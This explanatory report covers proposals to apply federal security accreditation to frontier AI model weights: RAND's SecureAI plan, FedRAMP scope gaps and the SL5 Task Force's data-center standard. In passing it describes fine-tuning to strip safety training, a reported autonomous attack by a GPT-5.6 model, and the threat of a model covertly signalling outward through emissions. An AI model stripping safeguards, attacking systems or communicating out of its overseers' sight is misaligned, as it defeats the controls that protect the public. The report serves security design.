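# Proposals to Extend Federal Security Accreditation to Frontier AI Model Weights

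## What does federal security accreditation cover, and why does it miss a developer's own systems?

Security accreditation, in US government usage, is a formal decision that a computer system or a building is secure enough for a stated use. An official makes the decision after an assessor has tested the system against a set list of safeguards. The best-known program is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which covers cloud services that agencies buy. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run stricter programs for their own data, and the Defense Department has another for its contractors' networks. All of these programs are meant to protect government information.

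Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable or nearly the most capable AI models, sell to many of these agencies. But the most valuable thing on a developer's own systems is usually the model, which belongs to the company. Several proposals would extend federal accreditation to the places where developers train and store their models. They include a FedRAMP branch for AI developers, an adaptation of the standards for secret systems, a defense procurement law and a set of high-security data centers.

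### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and what the model can do depends on them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, singles out weights because they combine the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive to build. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

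Someone who copies the weights skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parts, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words a model processes). RAND also thought the weights were easier to guard than the rest. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, but a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and few people need to read them in full.

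When someone steals a model's weights by copying them, the developer still has its model and may not notice the theft, which nobody can undo. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

Theft also removes the developer's control over how a model is used. A developer that serves a model over the internet can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. Someone who has the weights can use the model unmonitored and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, to undo its safety training or make it better at a harmful task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes malicious users doing this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and the same methods work on stolen weights.

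Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, so far with limited success. Unlearning is meant to delete hazardous knowledge from the model, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best methods. Another approach confines dangerous capabilities to separate modules that the developer can hold back when it publishes the model. Researchers have shown this only at small scale, and it would not help much against theft, because a thief with access to the developer's storage could take the modules too.

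### How accreditation works

The Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2016) divides the work into seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Most federal accreditation follows these steps, with local variations.

Under a federal standard called FIPS 199, an agency categorizes a system by the harm that a breach would do. It grades three kinds of loss separately: confidentiality (the wrong person reads the information), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (the people who need it cannot get at it). A loss is graded low if it would do limited damage, moderate if the damage would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three grades then applies to the whole system. A list of informants might rate low for availability but high for confidentiality, which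 would make the system that holds it high-impact.

The grade determines a starting list of controls, or safeguards, from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue titled *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements in the current release, in 20 families that range from access control (131 entries) to personnel security (17). No system needs all of them. The controls include dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action; least privilege, which limits each user to the access the job requires; and penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in. Agencies adjust the starting list to fit each system. When all systems of one kind need the same adjustments, a standards body can write them down once as an overlay, a set of additions and changes to the starting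 list.

Dual authorization and penetration testing would suit a store of model weights as well as they suit a tax database, because neither depends on whose information is at stake. The problem for AI developers is more where the control catalogue is mandatory than what it contains.

The system owner next puts the controls in place and documents how each one works. An assessor checks that they are present, operate as intended and produce the desired result. A senior official reads the findings, weighs the remaining risk and decides whether the system may operate. Monitoring continues for as long as the system operates. The decision covers only the systems inside the authorization boundary, which is defined in the documents. The assessor tests what is inside the boundary and, at most, reviews the connections that cross it.

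### The main programs

FedRAMP is run by the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. It is meant to have a cloud service assessed once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Its present form comes from an act of Congress at the end of 2022 and guidance from the White House budget office in July 2024. In the traditional process, an accredited private firm, called a third-party assessor, tests the service, and FedRAMP then certifies that the service has completed the process. FedRAMP does not authorize anyone to use the service or accept risk on an agency's behalf. Each agency makes that decision for its own use.

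FedRAMP changed its vocabulary in 2026, so earlier proposals use the older terms. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that a "FedRAMP authorization" is now a "FedRAMP Certification", and that Classes A to D replace the Low, Moderate and High levels. A more automated process called 20x is also replacing the traditional one, Rev5. According to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*, the new rules are optional from July 4, 2026 and mandatory from January 1, 2027, and applications for new Rev5 certifications end on June 11, 2027.

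Class A is an entry tier, suitable for pilots. FedRAMP (2026) describes Class B as an updated version of Low and Class C as the replacement for Moderate. Class D corresponds roughly to High and serves systems whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives. FedRAMP planned to pilot a 20x version of Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. The classes match the old levels only loosely because they measure how much evidence about its security a provider commits to supplying. FedRAMP warns that they do not show how secure a service is, and that some companies with world-class security programs stop at Class A or B to keep their government prices in line with their commercial ones. Requiring AI developers to reach Class D would therefore mainly require them to supply more evidence.

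Defense Department impact levels grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the military data they may hold. IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, IL4 for controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not classified), IL5 for the more sensitive part of that information and for unclassified national security systems, and IL6 for data up to Secret. The Pentagon adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's assessment. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants the cloud service a provisional authorization, and the military organization that wants to use the service makes the final decision.

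The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to a contractor's own network, so it comes closer to covering a developer's systems than the cloud programs do. It checks whether defense contractors protect the federal contract information and controlled unclassified information they handle. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves. Level 2 uses the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a shorter list for non-federal systems, and the contract determines whether the contractor or an outside assessor does the assessment. Level 3 adds protections against advanced attackers and is assessed by the government. The Pentagon's rule dates from October 2024, and the program's next phase halted in 2026. CMMC covers a contractor's systems because they hold government information, so it does not cover a network that holds only the company's own models.

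The intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) issued by the Director of National Intelligence. Under ICD 503, which covers computer systems, each agency's head, usually through a delegated official, decides whether a system's risk is acceptable. ICD 705 covers rooms and buildings for sensitive compartmented information, the intelligence material under the tightest access rules. Its technical specifications cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, soundproofing and stray electronic signals, and the agency head or a delegate must accredit the facility before anyone brings such material into it. A company normally encounters either directive through classified work, which requires a facility clearance, a government finding that the company may hold classified information.

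### Two copies of one model

A developer's training systems fall outside FedRAMP's assessment boundary because the boundary is based on federal customer data. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to submit for assessment everything likely to handle that data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider determines and documents what belongs to the service. It may describe other systems in a supplement, but it must clearly mark the supplement as separate, and the supplement gains no certification.

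The aim is to avoid spending effort on components that don't affect the service's security, which is sensible for most cloud software. But a computer cluster that trains a model on public text and licensed data may hold no federal customer data. In a 2025 draft boundary policy that never became final, FedRAMP gave development environments as one example of systems that may stay outside the boundary.

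A developer may not even need its own certificate. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report that also sketches a FedRAMP branch for developers, notes that federal agencies can reach OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude models through government-approved clouds. The developers can therefore serve government customers without applying the full set of controls to their internal development environments. For example, Microsoft's Azure Government offers OpenAI's models at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, according to *FedRAMP 20x* (2026), a guide by the vendor Precision Federal.

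OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example of this gap. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, which lets other software call its models, and said that agencies could use GPT-5.5 there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes these as versions of the commercial products, with some features not yet available. The government service uses a copy of GPT-5.5's weights, and the systems that handle agencies' prompts and documents have been through FedRAMP's process. OpenAI must also have had a copy of the weights on the cluster where it trained the model.

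If a thief steals the copy on the training cluster, the thief has GPT-5.5, because the weights are the same as those in the government service. But the theft does very little harm to federal data. No agency document has leaked, and the government service runs as before and can keep its certification.

OpenAI may still guard the training copy well, perhaps better than the copy in the government service, and other developers may do the same. Mitch and colleagues note that published security frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mix of standards, including SP 800-53. But FedRAMP gives no federal official a reason to check how well developers guard their training copies.

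The scope rule could be read to cover a developer's training cluster. An intruder who altered GPT-5.5 during training could cause the finished model to mishandle an agency's documents, and Mitch and colleagues worry about this kind of tampering in models that support military operations or intelligence analysis. One could therefore argue that the cluster is "likely to impact" the integrity of federal data and belongs inside the boundary. Some of the controls that keep out a saboteur would also keep out a thief, but the weights would be protected only as a by-product. This reading would not justify a control whose sole purpose was to stop copying, or the protection of a model that the government never uses.

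Individual agencies cannot easily fill this gap either. In a preview of the 2026 rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) bars agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

RAND's work on securing weights starts instead with every place a copy might be. It considered five environments: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public API, and installations run by a separate organization. A government service like OpenAI's resembles the public API. One of the 38 attack methods RAND catalogued is to find an additional, less secure copy, and RAND warned that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

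### RAND's five security levels

The protection a developer's training copy needs depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND's report sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by what it takes to stop each category. For each level it proposes a benchmark, a list of measures drawn up with the help of more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Three of the benchmarks borrow from the federal programs.

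| Level | Attacks that the system should stop | Federal standard in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | No accreditation standard |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals, at moderate effort | No accreditation standard |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | NIST SP 800-171 and, in future, CMMC Level 3 |
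| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

The federal standard in the right-hand column is one item in a long list of requirements, so meeting it alone does not satisfy the benchmark. Each benchmark also includes everything from the levels below it. At SL4, FedRAMP High is listed with hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store, confidential computing (which protects data even while a processor is working on it) and four independent layers of security. A developer could meet FedRAMP High on its training cluster and still lack most of what RAND thinks necessary against an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service.

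RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. It offered the benchmarks as guidance for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Anyone who wants to certify a developer at SL3 or SL4 would first have to turn the benchmarks into requirements that an assessor can test.

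## What would a FedRAMP extension for AI developers look like?

SecureAI Authorization, a version that RAND has worked out in some detail, would add a branch for AI developers to FedRAMP. Mitch and colleagues studied seven existing security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts from government and industry, and sketched several ways to hold AI developers to a common standard, including this one. RAND presents it as an illustration, alongside a mandatory regime and an industry-run one, and does not recommend it over the others.

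Under SecureAI, an agency could buy a model only if its developer held an authorization. Running the model on an approved cloud would no longer be enough. The assessment would also cover how the developer builds the model, because the plan grades the harm from someone tampering with the model or compromising it during development.

### From a White House memo to a new office

RAND's plan starts with a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), not an act of Congress. OMB is the White House budget office, which also sets rules for how agencies buy and run technology. The new memo would supplement M-22-18, OMB's 2022 memo on the security of the software that agencies use. According to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, M-22-18 and a companion memo required agencies to collect a form from each software seller attesting to its secure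 development practices.

M-22-18 was a sensible place to start because it dealt with how a company makes its software, whereas FedRAMP's scope depends on where agency data goes. RAND's supplement would extend the idea to frontier developers under the heading "secure by design", which means building security in from the start. SecureAI would also add an outside audit, which is better proof than a form that relies on the seller's word.

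Next, the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, would write a clause requiring every AI system in a federal contract to meet the new standard. The General Services Administration would then add a FedRAMP-AI extension to FedRAMP's program office, which would write the requirements for developers and check that they comply.

Existing law may not extend that far. FedRAMP treats software that a provider delivers separately, for an agency to install and run on its own systems, as excluded by statute. A developer that gave an agency a model to run on the agency's own machines might therefore fall outside the new branch. A training cluster that only its owner uses may also not count as a cloud service. An OMB memo cannot change a statute, so the new office might have to rely on the procurement clause for its right to inspect training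 clusters.

Mitch and colleagues propose several other bodies to work alongside the program office. A steering board of senior technology officials from Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and other agencies that use AI would set policy, settle disputes and approve authorizations for trusted developers. An advisory council from industry, universities and civil society would recommend new controls as attacks change. An accreditation team would do most of the daily work, drafting the technical controls, reviewing developers' vulnerability scans and penetration tests, and building a network of accredited assessors. It isn't quite clear who would have final authority, since both the board and the program office help approve authorizations.

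### Five steps to an authorization

A developer would go through these steps:

1. The program office sets an impact level of Low, Moderate or High, according to how agencies will use the model and how sensitive the data is.
2. The developer chooses an assessor that the office has accredited for AI work, and the assessor tests the developer's security.
3. The developer writes a system security plan, which shows how it meets the controls for its level, and submits the plan with supporting documents.
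4. The program office decides. If the developer meets the requirements, the office grants an authorization to operate, and agencies may contract for the model.
5. The developer keeps its authorization by scanning for vulnerabilities, updating its security, reporting incidents and undergoing periodic audits. The authorization lasts for a set period, such as two years, and a major change to the model triggers a reassessment sooner.

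RAND's summary table puts the security plan before the audit, which makes more sense because an assessor normally tests a system against its plan.

The program office would grant authorizations to operate, a decision FedRAMP now leaves to each agency. FedRAMP adopted the term "certification" to distinguish its own decision from an agency's, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Under the current rules, the office could only certify the developer.

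A two-year term seems long for an industry that replaces its best models every few months. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's government service offered GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and the newer GPT-5.6 models by August. If every new model counted as a major change, a developer might face several reassessments a year.

That would be excessive for protection against theft, because a new model on the same cluster sits behind the same defenses as the old one. The new office could borrow a distinction from FedRAMP's 2026 rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a provider reports an "adaptive" change, one without substantial new risks, within ten business days of finishing it. The provider must give 30 business days' notice before starting a "transformative" change, one that does bring such risks. The office could treat a new model on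 an unchanged cluster as adaptive and a move to a new data center as transformative.

The office could not use FedRAMP's definition of a reportable incident, though. FedRAMP providers must report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, and a Class D provider must make its first report of the more severe ones within 15 minutes. But a thief who copies weights from a training cluster may touch no federal data, so the developer might not have to report the theft. SecureAI asks developers to report security incidents, and the office would have to state that these include the theft of weights.

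### What happens to a developer that falls short

When monitoring finds a weakness, the developer must write a corrective action plan that describes the problem and the repair, names the people responsible and sets a completion date. The program office rates the risk as low, moderate or high. It may demand an immediate repair, require a temporary measure or allow more time.

If the developer still does not fix the problem, the office can order a new assessment and warn other agencies that use the developer's models. It can also suspend the authorization, which stops the developer from taking on new federal work, or revoke it.

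RAND's outline of SecureAI includes no fines. In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, overseers used penalties sparingly and usually gave companies a chance to correct their failings, so revocation would probably be rare. Revocation would also be a limited threat, because a developer that lost its authorization would lose its federal customers but could keep training and storing models on the same cluster, with the same weakness.

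### The three tiers

SecureAI sets a developer's tier by the data its model handles and the decisions the model informs. The controls would draw on NIST's standards for AI security once those exist. Until then, RAND suggests its own security levels, SL1 to SL5, as a starting point.

The Low tier is for models that work with personal or financial information, such as human resources records. Tampering with such a model could moderately harm government operations or national security. The developer would need security equivalent to SL1 to SL3, levels meant to protect against attackers ranging from amateurs to criminal syndicates. RAND's outline does not specify which of these levels a particular developer must reach.

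The Moderate tier is for models that handle data from national security systems. RAND's examples are law enforcement and the security of critical transportation and infrastructure. Tampering with these models could do serious harm, and the developer would need SL4, the level meant to protect against ordinary operations by foreign states.

The High tier is for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data, for instance in intelligence analysis and military decision-making. Tampering with these models could do severe or catastrophic harm, and the developer would need to meet SL5.

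No developer could reach the High tier soon. The group drafting a standard for SL5 aims to make that level possible only by 2028 or 2029. If SecureAI took effect before then, agencies could not buy any model for classified work unless OMB allowed exceptions.

The High tier also looks too strict for some of the work it covers. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, but the tier begins at Secret. A developer whose model handled only Secret data would have to protect its training cluster more heavily than the government protects the data itself.

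### One model, two grades

Suppose a personnel office wants to use GPT-5.6 to sort employee records, and an intelligence agency wants to use it to analyze Top Secret reports. SecureAI would put the first use in the Low tier and the second in the High tier, even though both agencies would use the same weights.

A thief who copied those weights from OpenAI's training cluster could do the same harm with them whichever agency was the customer, even one that used the model only to sort personnel records. Kelley reported that one of the GPT-5.6 models was involved in an autonomous digital attack only weeks before agencies got access.

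If OpenAI sold to both agencies, the program office would presumably apply the stricter grade, because OpenAI has only one training cluster to protect. The tiers work worse when different developers sell to different agencies. Two developers might have equally capable models, with one selling only to personnel offices and the other to intelligence agencies. The first would need SL3 at most, so SecureAI would not require it to withstand an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service. A foreign service that wanted such a model would steal it from the first developer.

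Mitch and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that developers may seek only the lower tiers, where obligations are minimal, or stay out of the program entirely. They also warn that burdensome requirements could discourage developers from seeking government contracts, which would limit agencies' access to advanced models. SL5 would impose the heaviest burden, so the tiers give developers a reason to avoid the most sensitive government work.

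Grading by use can also require unnecessary protection. If an intelligence agency used a model whose weights are public to process Top Secret reports, the High tier would require SL5 protection for a file that anyone can download. The agency would still need to know that nobody had tampered with the model, but measures to prevent copying would serve no purpose.

In RAND's defense, SecureAI is mainly meant to prevent tampering with models that the government relies on. Mitch and colleagues distinguish this goal from preventing the catastrophic results of theft or misuse. They designed a separate, mandatory plan chiefly to prevent theft, misuse and compromise across the industry.

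Grading the government's use of a model is reasonable when the threat is tampering. A saboteur who makes a model give misleading answers does far more damage if the model advises military commanders than if it sorts personnel records. A purchasing rule also needs some connection to what the government is buying, and the sensitivity of the work provides one.

This defense justifies the tiers better than it justifies the security levels that go with them. RAND built SL1 to SL5 around the theft of weights, and some of the measures do little against sabotage. For instance, SL4 limits how fast data can leave the weight store, which slows theft but does not hinder someone from slipping misleading examples into the training data. Theft also falls at least partly within SecureAI's aims, since RAND lists unauthorized access to model weights among the threats the plan should counter.

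A FedRAMP-AI office could fix much of this by giving each model one grade for the harm that tampering would do to its government users and another for the harm that a thief could do with the weights. The stricter grade would apply, much as a federal system already receives the highest of its three grades under FIPS 199. Estimating what a thief could do would be the hard part. RAND's mandatory plan uses the amount of computation used in training as a rough proxy. Even with this change, SecureAI would not cover developers that do not sell to the government.

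### What the government had done by late 2026

On January 23, 2026, OMB's director rescinded M-22-18, the memo that RAND's plan would supplement, along with its companion memo. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called their procedures "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of genuine investment in security. Agencies may still use the attestation form, but each agency now develops its own policy for checking the software and hardware it buys. The procurement clause has also lost its model because, as Crowell & Moring note, the administration had earlier retracted a directive to add the collection of these forms to the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

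OMB could still issue a new memo for AI developers, since RAND's plan uses M-22-18 only as a precedent. But in his memo, Vought rejects any "universal, one-size-fits-all method" of assuring security, and a single authorization for every developer that sells to the government would come close to one.

FedRAMP's efforts for AI companies have mostly aimed to get their products to agencies faster. In August 2025 it began prioritizing AI chatbots for federal workers. According to FedRAMP (2025), a service qualified if it offered business features such as single sign-on, kept customers' data separate, had either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and could be ready for a 20x authorization within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. The criterion most relevant to weights prohibits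 model information from training on a customer's data from leaving the customer's environment without permission. This protects the customer's data but not the developer's own model.

The 2026 rules did not add a separate track for AI developers either. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the June announcement of those rules, opened the 20x process to cloud providers in general. FedRAMP prefers narrow assessments, so a FedRAMP-AI extension could cover training clusters only if the risk of tampering or the danger of the model itself justified inspecting them.

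By November 2026, several AI companies had certificates for their government products. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to earn Class C under the full 2026 rules. ChatGPT held a Class C certificate from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B certificate. Anthropic had a product among the nearly 100 that had begun the process. No product yet had a 20x certificate at Class D. All of these certificates cover services that agencies can use, so they do not narrow the gap around training clusters.

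The General Services Administration has come closer to RAND's procurement clause. In fall 2026 it issued a clause for AI purchases, effective October 19, as a policy so that contracting officers could use it before any formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its output more biased or degrades its performance. The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

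SecureAI would need similar powers, and the agency could add the theft of weights to the events that a contractor must report. But the clause currently deals mostly with government data and how the model behaves. The June 2026 draft defined government data as what the government submits to a model and what the model generates under the contract, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so the term does not cover the model's weights.

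The final clause also applies to fewer companies. The June draft assigned duties to subcontractors by role, but the final version covers them only if they handle government data. The chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." SecureAI would need the opposite rule, because when a cloud company sells an agency access to someone else's model, the developer may never handle the agency's data. GSA's clause would then place no duties on the developer as a subcontractor. The cloud company must make its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, but only the developer can secure the cluster where it trained the model.

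## Can the standards for secret clouds and secure rooms be adapted to AI training?

RAND's SecureAI plan would require SL5 for models used in classified work, but RAND's benchmark for SL5 is too loose for an assessor to test a data center against. The SL5 Task Force, made up largely of security engineers, is writing a more exact one. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts from the government's rules for Secret clouds (IL6) and secure rooms (ICD 705) and adapts them for companies that train AI models.

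The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project within a non-profit, with participants from AI developers, chip makers, data center operators and government. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) report in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* that its technical side had 100 people by the time they published the standard in March 2026. Lisa Thiergart, the lead author, now runs Security Level 5 as a separate lab. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, reports that her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers.

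The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Constructing a shielded building or designing a new chip takes longer than that, so the first version of the standard, version 0.1, covers only the measures that a developer would have to start years ahead. An update on June 4, 2026 kept the same version number.

The standard assumes that the attacker is a state operation with about 1,000 experts, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can break in over a network, recruit employees, tamper with chips before delivery and pick up stray signals from outside the building. The standard therefore covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers. Even so, it aims only for security that could "plausibly thwart" such an operation.

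### An overlay on the federal catalogue

The Task Force wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, so readers can see exactly what SL5 changes. High-security organizations already use the catalogue, so they can adopt the overlay without starting over.

Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. AC-3(2), the control for dual authorization, lets each organization choose which commands need a second person's approval. The SL5 overlay applies this control mainly to operations on "covered models" (the models the standard protects) and on the cryptographic keys that guard them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must belong to the company's most heavily vetted group. The company must use technology to enforce the two-person rule, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it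 alone.

The overlay treats 43 controls in this way. A developer that met all 43 would still not have reached SL5, because the Task Force expects most of the controls in existing high-security lists to apply as well, and plans to take those from IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a prototype that lets users combine the lists, describes IL6 as a stack of four documents: FedRAMP High, the rules for national security systems (CNSSI 1253), an overlay for classified information, and the Pentagon's additions to FedRAMP. Where two of them conflict, the later one in the stack prevails. The prototype adds SL5 on top of the stack. It also offers options for developers that want to treat AI as an insider threat or that distrust their construction firms, along with two further options that are only placeholders.

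A detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5 does not exist yet, and IL6's requirements cannot all be copied unchanged. For example, IL6 is designed for staff with security clearances, whereas the SL5 standard relies on private vetting. Until such conflicts are resolved in the mapping, developers cannot tell which parts of IL6 they have to meet, and assessors cannot certify anyone at SL5.

### A network inside a network

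The design keeps the weights in a small network inside a larger one, the SL5 Network, where staff develop, train and use the protected models. The SL5 Network has no connection to outside networks. All of its equipment sits in Red Zones, which are hardened rooms or buildings, and the network may link Red Zones in different places.

The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that must read them directly, whether to train a model, run it or study its inner workings. Each enclave stays within a single facility. The Task Force calls the enclaves air-gapped, which normally means having no network connection, but staff elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send code and prompts into an enclave and receive the model's answers through controlled interfaces.

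NIST's CM-7(5) requires a system to block every program that is not on an approved list. The overlay applies this strictly in the enclaves, where only tested, cryptographically signed code may run and nobody may write and run code interactively. In the rest of the SL5 Network, researchers and AI models can run experimental code without a full human review, as long as it stays in a confined machine with few privileges.

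This is a sensible concession to how AI companies work. Researchers rewrite and rerun code all day, and reviewing every change would slow them badly. It also allows for automated research, in which a protected model designs experiments inside the enclave that are then run outside it.

But a developer could not sell a model to the public from the SL5 Network, because the network has no outside connections. Ten months before the standard came out, Thiergart (2025) gave a talk, *Security*, that listed several open problems, including whether a developer could keep serving its models at all under SL5. Under version 0.1, a developer that wanted customers would have to keep a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure, which is the weakness RAND warned about.

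The standard therefore best suits models that a developer has not released or keeps for its own research. MATS similarly describes the goal as protecting developers' "core internal operations". The standard would still protect a new model in the months before its release, when a theft would give a rival state the greatest lead. SecureAI's High tier requires a model to stay at SL5 while the government uses it, which the standard would not achieve unless the agency built its own Red Zone.

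### How long a theft would take

Model weights are unusually large for something so valuable, so limiting how fast data can leave a system can slow their theft. NIST's SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration (the removal of information from a system) and to test its defenses. The overlay adds a physical cap on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Hardware enforces the cap, so it holds even if an intruder controls the software undetected.

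The standard gives no figure for the cap. Each organization is supposed to choose one that makes theft infeasibly slow for the size of its models, and the standard lists the right threshold as an open question. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, for example, transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) out would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Cap on outbound data | Time for one terabyte to leave | Text that could leave each second |
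|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 tokens |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 310,000 tokens |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.1 million tokens |
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million tokens |

The right-hand column shows how the cap limits the developer, assuming four bytes per token, a rough average for English. If each running copy of a model writes 100 tokens a second, a cap of one megabit a second lets about 300 copies send out everything they write. A company that uses AI for much of its research might run many more.

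The Task Force suggests several ways to work within a low cap. The enclave can send only a model's answer, without its reasoning, or combine many results into one. A strong model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and a weaker model elsewhere on the SL5 Network could carry it out. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move into the enclave, where the cap does not apply to them, but then all their software has to meet the enclave's stricter rules.

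The figure of 93 days also somewhat overstates how long a theft would take, because a thief who controlled machines in the enclave could compress the weights first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually reduces a model's ability only a little, would cut the time to 23 days. If the developer kept the same model in two enclaves, the thief could take half from each and finish in 12 days. A developer should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest useful version of the model and divide it among all the enclaves that hold a copy.

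Even so, a theft that takes weeks gives the defenders many chances to notice it. The standard also calls for tracking bandwidth use and monitoring ordinary traffic for hidden data. A thief who used only a tenth of the one-megabit cap to avoid notice would need about 930 days to copy the uncompressed terabyte, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

A cap like this does much less to protect networks for classified documents. A ten-page report of perhaps 30 kilobytes would take a quarter of a second to send at one megabit per second. AI companies also have secrets that small. Thiergart pointed out that an advance in training methods may amount to a couple of lines of code. To protect those secrets, the standard has to rely on its other defenses, such as isolating the SL5 Network and vetting its users.

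### Chips that do not trust their servers

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Much of the standard therefore concerns AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the computation in training and running models. An accelerator normally takes its data and instructions from an ordinary processor in the same server, called the host. The host runs a lot of complex software, so an attacker has many ways to take it over.

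Under the standard, the accelerator must protect the weights even from its own host. It must block the host from reading sensitive memory, keep its cryptographic keys where the host cannot reach them, and encrypt what it sends to other accelerators. It must accept only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. NIST's IA-3 requires an organization to identify devices before they connect but lets the organization decide which devices this covers. The overlay specifies the accelerators in weight enclaves and requires each one to prove its identity and firmware version to the others before they exchange data.

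Signed code alone is not enough to protect the weights, because a hostile host could run small, individually approved operations in an order that leaks them. As one remedy, the Task Force suggests firmware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence. It does not yet know whether this is workable for training or for research that looks inside a model.

Much of the hurry is due to these features, because a chip company has to build them in before it sends the design to be manufactured. A developer that wants them by 2028 must therefore ask for them well in advance. The Task Force lists the timely supply of such chips as an open question. Buyers would test a sample of each delivery to check, for example, that the host cannot read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

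Racks that process covered models also need their own electromagnetic shielding, because equipment gives off signals that a nearby listener may be able to interpret. The specification is 100 decibels, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. The Task Force adds that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary these emissions to communicate with the outside, which was not a concern when the original rules were written. Whether racks need the full 100 decibels inside an already shielded building remains undecided.

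The rules for suppliers are much thinner. Ten of the 43 controls mostly refer to NIST SP 800-161, the federal guidance on supply-chain risk, with about a sentence on what to apply it to. An assessor would have little SL5-specific material to test there. This is a weakness because, according to the standard, someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. The government has a Trusted Foundry program for sensitive chips, but a private company can use it only under a government contract.

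### A secure room without a government accreditor

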